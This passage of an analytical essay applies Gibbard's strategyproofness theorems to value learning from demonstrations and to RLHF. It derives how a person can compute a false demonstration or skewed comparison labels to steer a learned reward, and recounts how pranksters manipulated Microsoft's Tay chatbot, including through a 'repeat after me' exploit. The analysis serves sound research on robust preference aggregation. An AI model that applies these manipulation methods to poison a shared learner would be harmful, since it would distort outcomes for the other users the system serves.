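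Gibbard called these schemes unattractive and proved that every strategyproof scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each either unilateral, meaning only one voter can affect the result, or duple, meaning only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options, and an option must have no chance of winning when everyone prefers the same other option to it, the only strategyproof schemes are probability mixtures of dictatorships.

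A stricter requirement is that no other lottery should be better for everyone. Suppose one person values a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. A coin toss between their favourites is worth 0.5 to each, but b is worth 0.9 to both. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof scheme with three or more options can meet this requirement only if it is an outright dictatorship.

The result about mixtures does not extend exactly to ballots that may rank options as equal. For example, a dictator could choose first and let a "prime henchman" choose among the options the dictator likes equally well. Neither can gain by lying, yet both have some influence. But whenever nobody is indifferent between any two options, every strategyproof rule must behave like one of the mixtures, and Gibbard considered that a serious enough defect.

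Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result from ballots to moves of any kind. The table lists the conditions of all four results.

| Result | What people do | Chance | Other conditions | What must follow if everyone always has a best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard, 1973, and Satterthwaite, 1975 | Submit any ranking | No | At least three possible winners | One person is a dictator |
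| Gibbard, 1973, game forms | Make any kind of move | No | At least three possible outcomes, any preferences over them | One person is a dictator |
| Gibbard, 1977 | Submit any ranking without ties | Yes | Finitely many options, voters who maximize expected utility | The scheme is a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes |
| Gibbard, 1978 | Make any kind of move | Yes | Finitely many options, players and moves, any utilities | The game form is such a mixture on a set of moves that includes a dominant strategy for every utility scale |

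The qualification in the last row is minor. Moves outside that set may lead to other results, but nobody needs to make them.

### From elections to demonstrations

Fickinger and colleagues applied these theorems to value learning in two papers from July and December 2020. Their multi-principal assistance game has a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a fixed number of steps. It is played by *N* people and one robot. Each person *i* has a private reward function *R*ᵢ, and *R*ᵢ(τ) is the total reward that person gets from a course of action τ.

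Each person performs a demonstration τᵢ. The robot observes the demonstrations but not the rewards, and then follows a course of action of its own, τ_R, with the aim of making

$$R_1(\tau_R) + R_2(\tau_R) + \dots + R_N(\tau_R)$$

as large as possible. Each person, meanwhile, wants to maximize

$$\beta\, R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(g(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N))\big]$$

where *g* is the mechanism that turns demonstrations into the robot's behaviour. The first term is what the person gets from their own demonstration, and the second is the reward they can expect from what the robot does afterwards. The consequence weight β is how much they care about the first relative to the second. The July paper expresses the two weights as shares that add up to one, so a small share for the demonstration corresponds to a small β.

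In Gibbard's terms, the demonstrations are the strategies, the robot's course of action is the outcome, and the game form is the process that turns the demonstrations into that course of action. In one example in the July paper, the system infers a reward function from each person's demonstrations, combines these functions into one and computes the best course of action for it. Gibbard's theorem applies to the whole process, so better inference or faster planning does not avoid it. The December paper adds that finitely many states, actions and steps allow only finitely many courses of action, as the 1978 theorem requires. In the simplest case, with a single step and no states, the game is an election in which casting a vote may itself bring a reward.

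The July paper states two impossibility results without proofs. According to Theorem 2, when β is small enough, every straightforward deterministic mechanism is either a duple mechanism, which limits the robot to two possible courses of action, or a dictatorship, in which one person chooses among all the possible courses.

Theorem 3, which covers mechanisms that use chance, states that any straightforward mechanism on the domain of "versatile" policies is a probability mixture of duple mechanisms and unilateral games. In a unilateral game, one person chooses from a set of lotteries over what the robot does. A policy is versatile if it is dominant for a range of utilities, not only in a borderline case. Fickinger and colleagues also show that a standard inverse reinforcement learning method is not straightforward. In a small gridworld, they compute a false demonstration that benefits the person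 giving it.

Theorem 2 requires a small β because Gibbard's players care only about the outcome, whereas people may also care about the demonstration itself. Suppose a false demonstration gets someone 5 more units of reward from the robot but loses them 10 units while they perform it. If β is 0.1, the loss counts for only 1 unit and they still gain by lying, but if β is 1, they end up worse off.

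### Learning from behaviour and correcting for lies

The broader theorem also covers value learners that observe what people do, because a strategy in it can be any action that a person chooses. Walking around a rug, for example, is a strategy if the person could have walked across it and the robot's later behaviour depends on which they did. The reply that actions are harder to fake than votes might answer a theorem about ranked ballots, but not this one. Faking an action may well take more effort than faking a ballot, but only that effort protects the robot, so it has no such protection when an action is easy to fake.

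A system that tries to recognize lies and correct for them can still be manipulated, because the correction becomes part of the mechanism to which people respond. In the Borda example, the lie worked through the lower places on the ballot, so a system could correct for it by counting only first choices. With honest ballots, a and b would then have two votes each and c one, and a would win the tie. But the c-supporter, who likes a least, could vote for b and make b win by 3 to 2, so the correction replaces one profitable lie with another. By Gibbard's theorem, every correction leaves a profitable lie in some situation, as long as at least three outcomes remain possible and nobody is a dictator.

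The revelation principle explains why cleverness cannot help here. Suppose some sophisticated mechanism *g* were straightforward, and let σᵢ(*P*) be a dominant strategy for person *i* with preferences *P*. A designer could replace the mechanism with a questionnaire that asks people for their preferences and then plays those strategies for them:

$$v(P_1, \dots, P_n) = g(\sigma_1(P_1), \dots, \sigma_n(P_n))$$

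Answering truthfully is then a dominant strategy, because the questionnaire already makes the best move for someone with those preferences. A questionnaire that rewards honesty can therefore achieve anything that a straightforward mechanism can. So a clever system can succeed only if such a questionnaire exists, and under Gibbard's conditions the only such questionnaires are dictatorial or limited to two outcomes.

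A system in which honesty isn't always best whatever the others do may still meet a weaker standard. Economists often require only that honesty be best on average, given what each person believes about the others and assuming the others are honest too. Beliefs about the others can also matter in the Borda example. Suppose the a-supporter values a at 1, b at 0.8 and c at 0, and thinks there is an even chance that the other four vote honestly or that the other a-supporter and both b-supporters lie as described above. An honest ballot makes b win in both cases, which is worth 0.8. The false ballot makes a win in the first case and c in the second, worth 0.5 on average, so honesty is better. If b were worth only 0.4, lying would be better.

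A designer who knows roughly what people want and what they expect of each other can choose a rule under which people do best, on average, by reporting honestly. The revelation principle also applies here. If people would exaggerate in a predictable way, the designer can build the same exaggeration into the system and let them report truthfully. But the guarantee depends on the designer knowing what people believe, and someone who expects others to lie may have no reason to be honest.

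The principle also has limits in practice. People may not realize that honesty is their best strategy. Economists call a mechanism "obviously strategy-proof" if people can recognize this without working through everything others might do. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* lists several rules that meet this stricter standard under some procedure, but not when the designer simply asks everyone for their preferences. One of them selects an option along a single scale, such as a thermostat setting. A questionnaire may also be a poor substitute for a demonstration, because it removes the real consequences that the demonstration has for the person.

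### Evidence that people do not control

In Gibbard's framework, the outcome depends only on what people choose to do, so the theorem doesn't apply to a system that learns from something else. Suppose the thermostat measured how much each person was shivering or sweating instead of taking requests. If people couldn't influence those signals, they couldn't misreport, and the thermostat could safely use the average.

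A system that could detect only large lies would limit the damage from misreporting without removing it. The December paper by Fickinger and colleagues mentions an economic model of this kind, called partial verification. Suppose sensors could expose any request more than two degrees from what the person really wanted. People could still exaggerate by up to two degrees, but the average would stay within two degrees of its honest value. Fickinger and colleagues also note that the people who taught the chatbot Tay, unlike those in ordinary chat logs, knew there was a system to influence.

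This protection fails once people can act on what they know. Someone who learns that the thermostat reads skin temperature can hold a cold drink to get more heat. That is a strategy, so the theorem applies again. Keeping people unaware might keep the data accurate, but it would mean learning from them without their consent. Reflexes and other signals that people cannot control may show that someone is cold, but they reveal little about how that person wants a city to spend its transport budget.

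### When preferences are restricted

Gibbard's theorems also assume that people may have any preferences over the outcomes. The median thermostat avoids manipulation because each person has a single favourite temperature. Fickinger and colleagues set restrictions like this aside in December, arguing that real tasks often have reward functions with several peaks. They also set aside the assumption that makes payments work, that people value money in the same simple way whatever the outcome.

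However, their own model may contain a restriction that matters. The value of a course of action in the model is the sum of the rewards for its individual states or actions, which can rule out some rankings of the possible courses of action. Suppose a robot works for two hours and can spend each one in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Ana and Ben each place a fixed value on an hour of work in each place. The robot does what Ana demonstrates in the first hour and what Ben demonstrates in the second.

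Each person does best by demonstrating their favourite, whatever the other does, so the mechanism is straightforward. It is neither duple nor dictatorial, because there are nine possible schedules and neither person controls the whole of one. It is therefore a counterexample to Theorem 2 unless we add the condition that people's rewards could rank the possible courses of action in any order. The July paper mentions this condition when it describes Gibbard's theorem, but does not show that its own model meets it. The condition holds in the single-step election and when the states record everything that has happened so far.

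Many value learners assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, such as time spent in each kind of place. If each person controls a fixed share of the robot's time, and nothing done in one share affects what is possible in another, nobody can gain by misrepresenting a reward of this kind. But this holds only if people's actual preferences fit the formula, which the programmer's choice of formula does not guarantee. If a job is worth nothing to Ana unless the robot spends two hours in the same place, her best demonstration depends on Ben's, so the mechanism is no longer straightforward.

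Taking turns can also be wasteful. The December paper gives an example in which one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. If these are Ana's and Ben's values for an hour in the kitchen, the garage and the garden, then an hour in the kitchen followed by an hour in the garden is worth 0.6 to each of them, while two hours in the garage would be worth 0.8 to each.

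### What the theorem leaves open

Every non-trivial value learner can be manipulated where Gibbard's conditions hold. But a mechanism counts as manipulable if misreporting would benefit someone in even one possible situation, however rare. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why people might not manipulate a rule even when they could, and quotes a handbook that describes the ignorance and stupidity needed as "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". Ignorance and stupidity offer some protection when people have to find a beneficial lie themselves, but software could find it for them. The December paper gives an efficient procedure for finding one against a common class of learners.

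The paper also includes a small calculation that helps to distinguish whether manipulation is possible from how common it is. Three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Each person's utilities for the options add up to 1. If people care only about the result, one third of all possible utility functions are manipulable, meaning that the best vote depends on how the others vote.

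This figure comes from the one situation in which a lie can help, when one of the other two people votes for your second choice and the other votes for your third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for your second choice makes it win. The lie therefore helps if your second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of a third of the utility functions. If the others vote at random, they split this way two times in nine, so lying helps in about 7% of cases overall. The gain is at most 1/6, because a second choice cannot be worth more than 1/2. These figures are for one tiny election, and a robot that learns a complicated task from demonstrations could be much easier or much harder to exploit.

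Gibbard's theorem also does not imply that manipulation is harmful overall. In the Borda example, a single lie replaces b with a. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, the a-supporters value b at 0.1, the b-supporters value a at 0.9, and the c-supporter values b at 0.1. The lie then raises total welfare from 2.3 to 3.8, because ranked ballots do not record how strongly people feel. But if all four a- and b-supporters lie, c wins and total welfare falls to 1.

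## How a false demonstration steers the robot

Gibbard's theorem implies that someone can profit from a lie in some situation, but it doesn't show how to find the lie. In 2020 Fickinger and colleagues worked out how to find it for one widely used family of learners, which includes the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes. These learners fit the robot's behaviour to the average of what people demonstrate, so a person can influence that behaviour only by changing the average.

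### Why the learner matches the average

A feature count is the total of some measurable feature along a course of action. Ziebart and colleagues described each taxi route by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They assumed that a route's value to the driver is a weighted sum of its counts. The learner has to find the weights, written *w*, and φ(τ) denotes the counts along a course of action τ.

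Abbeel and Ng had already proposed that the robot's average counts should equal the demonstrator's. Many patterns of behaviour can meet that requirement, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the one that is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids adding preferences that the data do not support. The probability of a course of action is then

$$P(\tau \mid w) \propto e^{\,w \cdot \phi(\tau)}$$

and the learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Raising the weight on a feature makes demonstrations with a lot of it more probable and demonstrations with little of it less probable. These effects balance when the count that the model predicts equals the average count in the data. If *N* people give one demonstration each, the best weights satisfy

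$$\mathbb{E}_w[\phi(\tau)] = \frac{\phi(\tau_1) + \phi(\tau_2) + \dots + \phi(\tau_N)}{N}$$

This is a sensible target when there is only one person. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features, a robot that matches the person's feature counts earns the same reward, even if its weights are wrong. With several people, each controls one term of the sum on the right.

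### The best false demonstration

Suppose a person wants the robot's counts to be φ\*. If we put φ\* on the left of the last equation and solve for that person's own demonstration, we get

$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi^* - \sum_{j \ne i} \phi(\tau_j)$$

The person's target is *N* times the counts they want from the robot, minus the sum of the counts everyone else demonstrates. If no possible demonstration has the target counts, Fickinger and colleagues choose the closest one by squared distance.

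Suppose Ana and Ben share a robot for ten hours, which it can spend gardening or cleaning. Ana demonstrates 4 hours of gardening. Ben wants 8, and is less happy the further the robot is from that. If he demonstrates 8, the average is 6. By the formula, he would need to demonstrate 2 × 8 − 4 = 12 hours to bring the average to 8, but with only ten hours available, he can show at most 10. That raises the average to 7, leaving Ben one hour short of what he wants instead of two.

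The same lie distorts the robot's estimate of what the group wants. If the robot treats each hour as a separate choice, an average of 6 hours implies a gap of about 0.41 between the weights on gardening and cleaning, and an average of 7 implies a gap of about 0.85. Two extra hours in one demonstration therefore more than double the apparent strength of the group's preference.

Exaggeration helps Ben, but the length of the day limits how much he can exaggerate. If he wanted only 6 hours, he could demonstrate 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 and get exactly what he wanted. Ana can exaggerate too. When Ben demonstrates 10 hours, her formula gives 2 × 4 − 10 = −2, so she demonstrates no gardening and the average falls to 5. Neither can then do better by changing only their own demonstration. The robot has seen Ben only garden and Ana only clean, although Ben wanted 8 hours of gardening and Ana wanted 4.

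The required exaggeration also grows with the size of the group. In a group of *N* people, it is *N* − 1 times the gap between what the person wants and the average of the others' demonstrations. If Ben faced nine people like Ana, he would need to demonstrate 44 hours. Demonstrating 10 instead of 8 would raise the average only from 4.4 to 4.6. One person's lie therefore has little effect in a large group, although many people who exaggerate in the same direction can still move the average a long way.

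### Matching the average and maximizing the reward

Ben's wish for exactly 8 hours of gardening does not fit the learner's model, which treats reward as a weighted sum, so the ninth hour is worth as much as the first. Unless they valued the two tasks equally, someone with such a reward would want either ten hours of gardening or none, and so could not exaggerate any further.

More generally, if people's rewards really are weighted sums of the features and the robot matches the average exactly, nobody gains by lying. Ben's expected reward from the robot is

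$$w_B \cdot \mathbb{E}[\phi(\tau_R)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} w_B \cdot \phi(\tau_j)$$

where *w*_B is his true weights. He controls only his own term, and he makes it as large as possible by demonstrating what he likes best. In expected reward, this robot is equivalent to one that draws a demonstration at random and copies it. That is a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof.

This qualifies the claim by Fickinger and colleagues that feature-matching algorithms are easy to manipulate. A lie can benefit the liar when people's preferences don't fit the formula, as in Ben's case, or when the robot uses the inferred weights to find the best course of action instead of matching the average. In the ten-hour example, an average of 6 hours of gardening gives gardening a slightly higher weight than cleaning, and a robot that maximizes this reward gardens for all ten hours.

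Suppose instead that Ben values an hour of gardening at 0.9, an hour of cleaning at 1 and an hour of cooking at 0. He shares the robot with Cara, who demonstrates ten hours of gardening, and Dan, who demonstrates ten hours of cooking. The table shows what Ben gets from each kind of robot.

| Ben demonstrates | Average hours of gardening, cleaning and cooking | Worth to Ben if the robot matches the average | Worth to Ben if the robot maximizes the inferred reward |
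|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of cleaning (honest) | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 on average, with ties broken by lot |
| Ten hours of gardening (false) | 6.7, 0, 3.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The lie leaves Ben slightly worse off if the robot matches the average, but much better off if the robot maximizes the inferred reward. In the second case, the robot acts as if it were counting votes, and Ben does better by supporting his second choice than by letting his first choice tie.

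### The gridworld experiment

In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues tested a maximizing robot in a simulated 5-by-6 grid. Three features described each square, and each run started in the bottom left corner and lasted 40 steps. Two simulated people gave one demonstration each. The robot pooled the demonstrations, inferred a single reward function by the maximum-entropy method and followed the best policy for it.

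One person was always honest. The other had weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on the three features and used a solver to look for the best demonstration. The solver balanced the reward from the demonstration itself against the distance from the target counts:

$$w_2 \cdot \phi(\tau_2) - \lambda\,\big\lVert \phi(\tau_2) - (2\phi^* - \phi(\tau_1)) \big\rVert^2$$

The number λ sets how much the robot's later behaviour matters. A similar target had already proved useful in work on teaching a robot that has only one user. In that case, *N* is 1 and there is nothing to subtract, so the target is what that user wants. Once the data includes a second person, the same teaching method becomes a way to manipulate the robot.

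When the honest person cared only about the first feature (weights of 1, 0 and 0), which the strategic person also valued, the best demonstration the solver found for the strategic person was the honest one. When the honest person cared only about the third feature, the two people valued nothing in common, and the best demonstration the solver found was a false one. This fits the idea that the incentive to lie grows with the conflict of interest, but two cases are too few to establish it.

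Both cases are needed because a single profitable lie would not show that the mechanism isn't straightforward. Here the best demonstration changed with the other person's preferences, so no demonstration was best in both cases. However, Fickinger and colleagues describe their solver as heuristic and its answers as approximate. The solver also scores a demonstration by its distance from the target counts, because the robot's actual response is hard to optimize directly. This can matter because, as the table above shows, the same average can lead to very different behaviour depending on how the robot uses it. The experiment is good evidence that this mechanism is manipulable, but it doesn't measure how often or by how much.

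The study also used only one small environment and had no human participants. The strategic person only ever faced an honest opponent. The December work varied how much that person cared about their own demonstration, which is relevant to whether real consequences keep people honest. Systems trained on comparisons raise a separate question, because they have no demonstrations to average.

The strategic person also knew exactly what the other would demonstrate, which real people seldom do. As with the thermostat, though, a rough guess is often enough. In the ten-hour example, Ben's best demonstration is 10 hours whether Ana shows 0, 4 or 6, so he only needs to know that she will show no more than 6.

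### Whether the lie is too hard to find

*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) begins by showing that voters can quickly find profitable lies under several common rules, including the Borda count. Researchers who study voting had hoped that the search might take too long. A voter who knows the other ballots can put her favourite first, then fill each lower place with any option that doesn't stop the favourite from winning. In the earlier Borda example, the a-supporter would need three checks to find the winning lie, learning that b cannot go second, that c can, and that b can then go last.

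Bartholdi and colleagues then found that this procedure fails against second-order Copeland, a rule that chess federations use in some form to break ties. The rule compares the options in pairs and scores each by how many others it beats. If options tie, the winner is the one whose defeated rivals have the highest total score. Moving an option up the ballot can therefore help its rivals in ways that are hard to foresee. They proved that finding a ballot that makes a chosen option win is NP-complete, so a fast general method for doing it would also provide fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast solution.

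In December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues argued that feature-matching learners lack this protection. They said a person can compute the best false demonstration in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Checking every possible demonstration would be impractical, because a person who can move in four directions has about 10²⁴ possible sequences of 40 moves. Their method instead uses the probability of being in each square and making each move at each step, which takes only 4,800 numbers in a grid of 30 squares. The probabilities must be consistent from one step to the next, and the solver looks for the set whose expected counts come closest to the target. This is a standard problem that can be solved quickly, and the researchers report that it took very little time in the gridworld.

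The argument has a gap, because the solution can be a mixture of routes, such as an even chance of going left or right, while each person gives only one demonstration. Finding the single route that comes closest to an arbitrary target can be much harder. Suppose each step lets a person collect either a certain number of points or none, and the target is half of all the points. Deciding whether any route hits the target exactly is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. Yet *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) uses the partition problem to illustrate how little such results may protect anyone in practice. The problem is easy when the numbers are small, and good approximations are easy to find even when they are not. An approximation is enough for a person to gain by lying if it gets them a better result than an honest demonstration would.

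The same objection applies to voting. NP-completeness guarantees that some cases are hard, but the cases that occur in practice may be easy. Experiments in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (Walsh 2010) increased Walsh's doubts that complexity is a barrier at all. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that under any reasonable rule with three options, a random false ballot from a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. Faliszewski and Procaccia point out that results of this kind assume that every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that real votes seldom satisfy. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) likewise argues that studies of how often manipulation is easy depend too much on particular distributions to replace worst-case results.

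Manipulators' limited knowledge of other votes may protect a voting rule better than their limited computing power. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters. The networks had only partial information about the other votes. They learned to exploit the Borda count but had little success against instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. With full information, a manipulator could gain quite a lot by exploiting instant runoff.

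A learner that averages demonstrations seems closer to the Borda count in this respect. It adds each person's contribution to the others', so it is easy to predict which way a lie will move the average. A designer could choose a learner whose response is harder to predict, but honest people would probably find that learner harder to teach.

### Microsoft's chatbot Tay

Fickinger and colleagues offer the chatbot Tay as a real case of the problem. Pranksters sent it a large number of extreme messages. The extremeness resembles Ben's ten hours of gardening, since someone who wants the chatbot to be slightly ruder than other users do has an incentive to be much ruder than that when talking to it.

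It is less clear that Tay's worst remarks came from learning. Microsoft did describe Tay as a learning system, saying that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram 2016). But according to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database, 4chan users also exploited a function that made Tay repeat whatever they typed after "repeat after me". A 2016 press report in the same database, based on a look through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, attributed many of the nastiest to such copying, though not all. Someone who uses this function is giving Tay a command, which Tay can follow without inferring anything about preferences.

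Sending many messages is also different from misreporting. The 4chan post that drew attention to Tay urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. In the ten-hour example, if Ben could give nine demonstrations to Ana's one, he could honestly show 8 hours each time and raise the average to 7.6, higher than he raised it by lying once. A rule that rewards honesty would not help here, so the remedy is to limit how much each person counts.

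The remaining pranksters did try to change how Tay talked. They were misreporting only if their messages were more offensive than they wanted Tay to be. If they wanted Tay to be that offensive, they were expressing a real preference, however unpleasant. One way to tell would be to watch what they did as Tay changed. Someone who was exaggerating would tone down their messages as Tay got closer to what they wanted, just as Ben's best demonstration would fall from 10 back to 8 if Ana began to demonstrate 8 hours. A saboteur would have no reason to stop. Microsoft suspended Tay's account too soon for anyone to find out which kind the pranksters were.

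## Whether systems trained on people's comparisons can be manipulated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, not from demonstrations it could average. Three groups of researchers have studied whether people can gain by choosing dishonestly, and their results seem to conflict. The first group found that standard RLHF ranks answers as a Borda count does, and Borda counts reward tactical voting. The second showed that a single person can manipulate RLHF methods designed for people who disagree. The third proved that RLHF can be strategyproof if it pools everyone's labels. The systems they studied differ in how they combine people's labels and how they use the resulting scores.

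### How comparisons become a Borda count

When people disagree, one score per answer can't fit everyone's choices, so the scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula are a compromise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that these scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In the earlier election with five voters, for example, the options with 7, 6 and 2 points have Borda scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2.

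Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If the scores *r* fit the data as well as possible, no small change to any one of them can improve the fit. For every answer *y*, this requires

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over alternatives } z \text{ of } \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(z)}}$$

The left side is how often people chose *y*, and the right side is how often the formula predicts they would. The right side grows with *r*(*y*), so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived the equation for data that follow the formula before Bradley and Terry published their paper.

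The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models are trained on limited data and must also score answers that nobody compared. Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

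Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because voters are known to have one under the Borda count. They did not construct a lie that gets an annotator a better result from a trained model. The conclusion also depends on how the system uses the scores. In a Borda election, the option with the most points wins, and they likewise describe RLHF as a search for the highest-scoring option. A system that sometimes gives lower-scoring answers works differently, so a lie that would succeed in the election may not help the annotator.

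### Systems that estimate each person separately

A developer may have good reasons to avoid the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers. Most of these customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This benefits most users slightly and harms a few severely, but the Borda count measures how many people prefer an answer, not how much it matters to them.

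One remedy is to estimate each person's reward function separately and choose the answer with the highest total. This takes the strength of people's preferences into account, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues demonstrate this with two people and two features, say humour and detail. The first person cares only about humour, so her weights are (1, 0), and the second cares only about detail, so his are (0, 1). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0).

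| First person's reported weights | Apparent total for a | Apparent total for b | System's choice | True utility for the first and second person | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | 1 | 3/4 | a | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, −1), false | 1/2 | 3/4 | b | 3/4 and 0 | 3/4 |

The first person pretends to dislike detail, which cancels out the second person's preference for it. She gains 1/4, he loses 1/2, and total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4.

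To misreport on this pair, she only has to choose her real favourite, b, more often than she honestly would. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with her true weights would choose b over a 56% of the time, while someone with the false weights would choose it 68% of the time.

Protecting the worst-off person does not solve the problem. MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to do this, chooses the answer whose lowest individual utility is highest. In a variant of the example, the second person values humour and detail with weights (1/2, 1/2). Answer a is then worth 1/2 to each person, while b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second, so the method should choose a. If the first person again reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to her, and the method chooses b. Total welfare rises slightly, from 1 to 9/8, but the second person, whom the rule was supposed to protect, falls from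 1/2 to 3/8.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also use a feature that nobody cares about to show how much harm one strategic labeler can do. Suppose ten people each value an answer's usefulness at 0.1 per unit, and an eleventh cares only about a niche topic, which she values at 1. The system allows no one's overall weight to exceed 1. Answer a is almost perfectly useful, so it is worth about 1 to the ten people together. Answer b is useless and full of emojis, the feature nobody cares about. It barely touches on the niche topic, so it is worth only 0.01 to the eleventh person.

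If everyone is honest, the system chooses a. Suppose the eleventh person instead claims to care only about emojis, with a weight of 1. If b has very slightly more emojis than a has usefulness, the system chooses b. Total welfare drops from about 1 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the remaining welfare can be arbitrarily small.

The example works only because the other ten people have much weaker preferences than the system allows. If each of them valued usefulness at 1, answer a would be worth about 10, and no single report within the limit could outweigh that. The result shows how bad the worst case can be, but not how much damage to expect from a typical lie. The result also depends on the system always choosing the answer with the highest apparent total, so in the example even a minimal lead replaces a good answer with a useless one every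 time.

### Following a randomly drawn labeler

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied the more common kind of RLHF, which pools all the labels and ignores who gave them. In their model, each query *z* is a choice between two answers. Let *d* be the difference between the answers' features, *m* the share of labels that favour the first answer, *p* the chance that the trained model picks it, and *q* how often the query comes up. When the scores fit the labels as well as possible,

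$$\sum_z q_z\, p_z\, d_z = \sum_z q_z\, m_z\, d_z$$

The left side describes what the model does, and the right side describes what the labelers did. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, multiplying both sides by her weights shows that the model gives her the same average utility as a system that picks a labeler at random for each query and follows that labeler's choice.

The equation behind the Borda result is a special case of this one, in which every answer has its own feature. Both results come from how the fit balances predictions against labels. Feature matching has the same property, which is why a robot that matched the average demonstration was equivalent to one that copied a demonstration at random.

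Under random selection, labelers do best by answering honestly if labels are noise-free, meaning that an honest labeler always chooses the answer they prefer. A labeler affects the result only when the system draws them, and then they want it to choose the answer they prefer. If everyone labels the same share of each query, the mechanism is a random dictatorship, which Gibbard had already shown to be strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that other rules, such as following the majority on each query, are also strategyproof in their model. Gibbard's theorems do not rule this out, because utility here adds up across queries, as it did across hours when Ana and Ben each controlled one hour of a robot's time.

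The result requires the mix of queries in training to match the mix in use. Suppose one answer in every training pair is both funnier and longer, by one unit each. A labeler has a weight of 1 on humour and −2 on length, so her honest choice is the shorter, duller answer. Her choice doesn't show which feature she objected to, so the system lowers both weights equally. If users later face choices where one answer is a unit funnier and half a unit shorter, the system will tend to reject that answer, although she would prefer it. She gets a better result by choosing the longer, funnier answer in training, even though she likes it less. If both kinds of pair had appeared equally often in training and in use, the equivalence would have held and this lie would not have helped her.

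The result also assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of the features the system uses. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that richer features can represent more complicated preferences, but that the guarantee is only approximate if the features leave out something people care about. The guarantee is also only approximate if training changes the model's features along with its weights.

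### Choosing the best answer or sampling

The third condition is that the model samples its answers. If it predicts that people would choose the first of two answers 60% of the time, it must give that answer 60% of the time. If a system always gives the more popular answer, a small change in the labels can completely change its behaviour.

The earlier Borda example shows the difference. One person who preferred option a to b and b to c made option a win by falsely ranking c above b. Suppose the same five people now give noise-free comparisons, each labelling every pair equally often, and the liar values a at 1, b at 0.2 and c at 0. The table shows what the lie achieves under three ways of using the fitted scores.

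| How the system uses the scores | Chances of a, b and c if everyone is honest | Chances of a, b and c after the lie | Liar's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the top-scoring answer, with ties going to a | 0%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% | Rises from 0.20 to 1.00 |
| Draws two answers at random and samples between them | 40%, 47%, 13% | 40%, 40%, 20% | Falls from 0.49 to 0.48 |
| Samples from all three, in proportion to *e* to the power of the score | 38%, 51%, 11% | 41%, 41%, 18% | Rises from 0.48 to 0.49 |

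In the second row, each answer's chance is proportional to its Borda score. The lie moves probability from b to c and leaves a's chance unchanged, so it can only hurt the liar. The scores are the same in the first row, but there the lie wins the election. The claim by Siththaranjan and colleagues that RLHF ranks answers as a Borda count does is therefore compatible with the claim by Wojtowicz and colleagues that RLHF can be strategyproof.

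The third row shows that sampling alone does not guarantee this. When the system samples from all three answers at once, lowering b's score leaves more probability for a as well as for c. The lie benefits anyone who shares the liar's ranking but values b at less than about a third. Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof covers only choices between two answers, as in the second row. A language model can give a vast number of answers to a prompt, so its situation is closer to the third row. The liar gains little in this example, but the proof still does not show that an ordinary chatbot is strategyproof.

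Language models usually fall somewhere between the first and third rows. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard training goal, which rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. At the ideal solution, the chance of an answer is

$$P(y) \propto P_{\text{before}}(y)\, e^{c\,r(y)}$$

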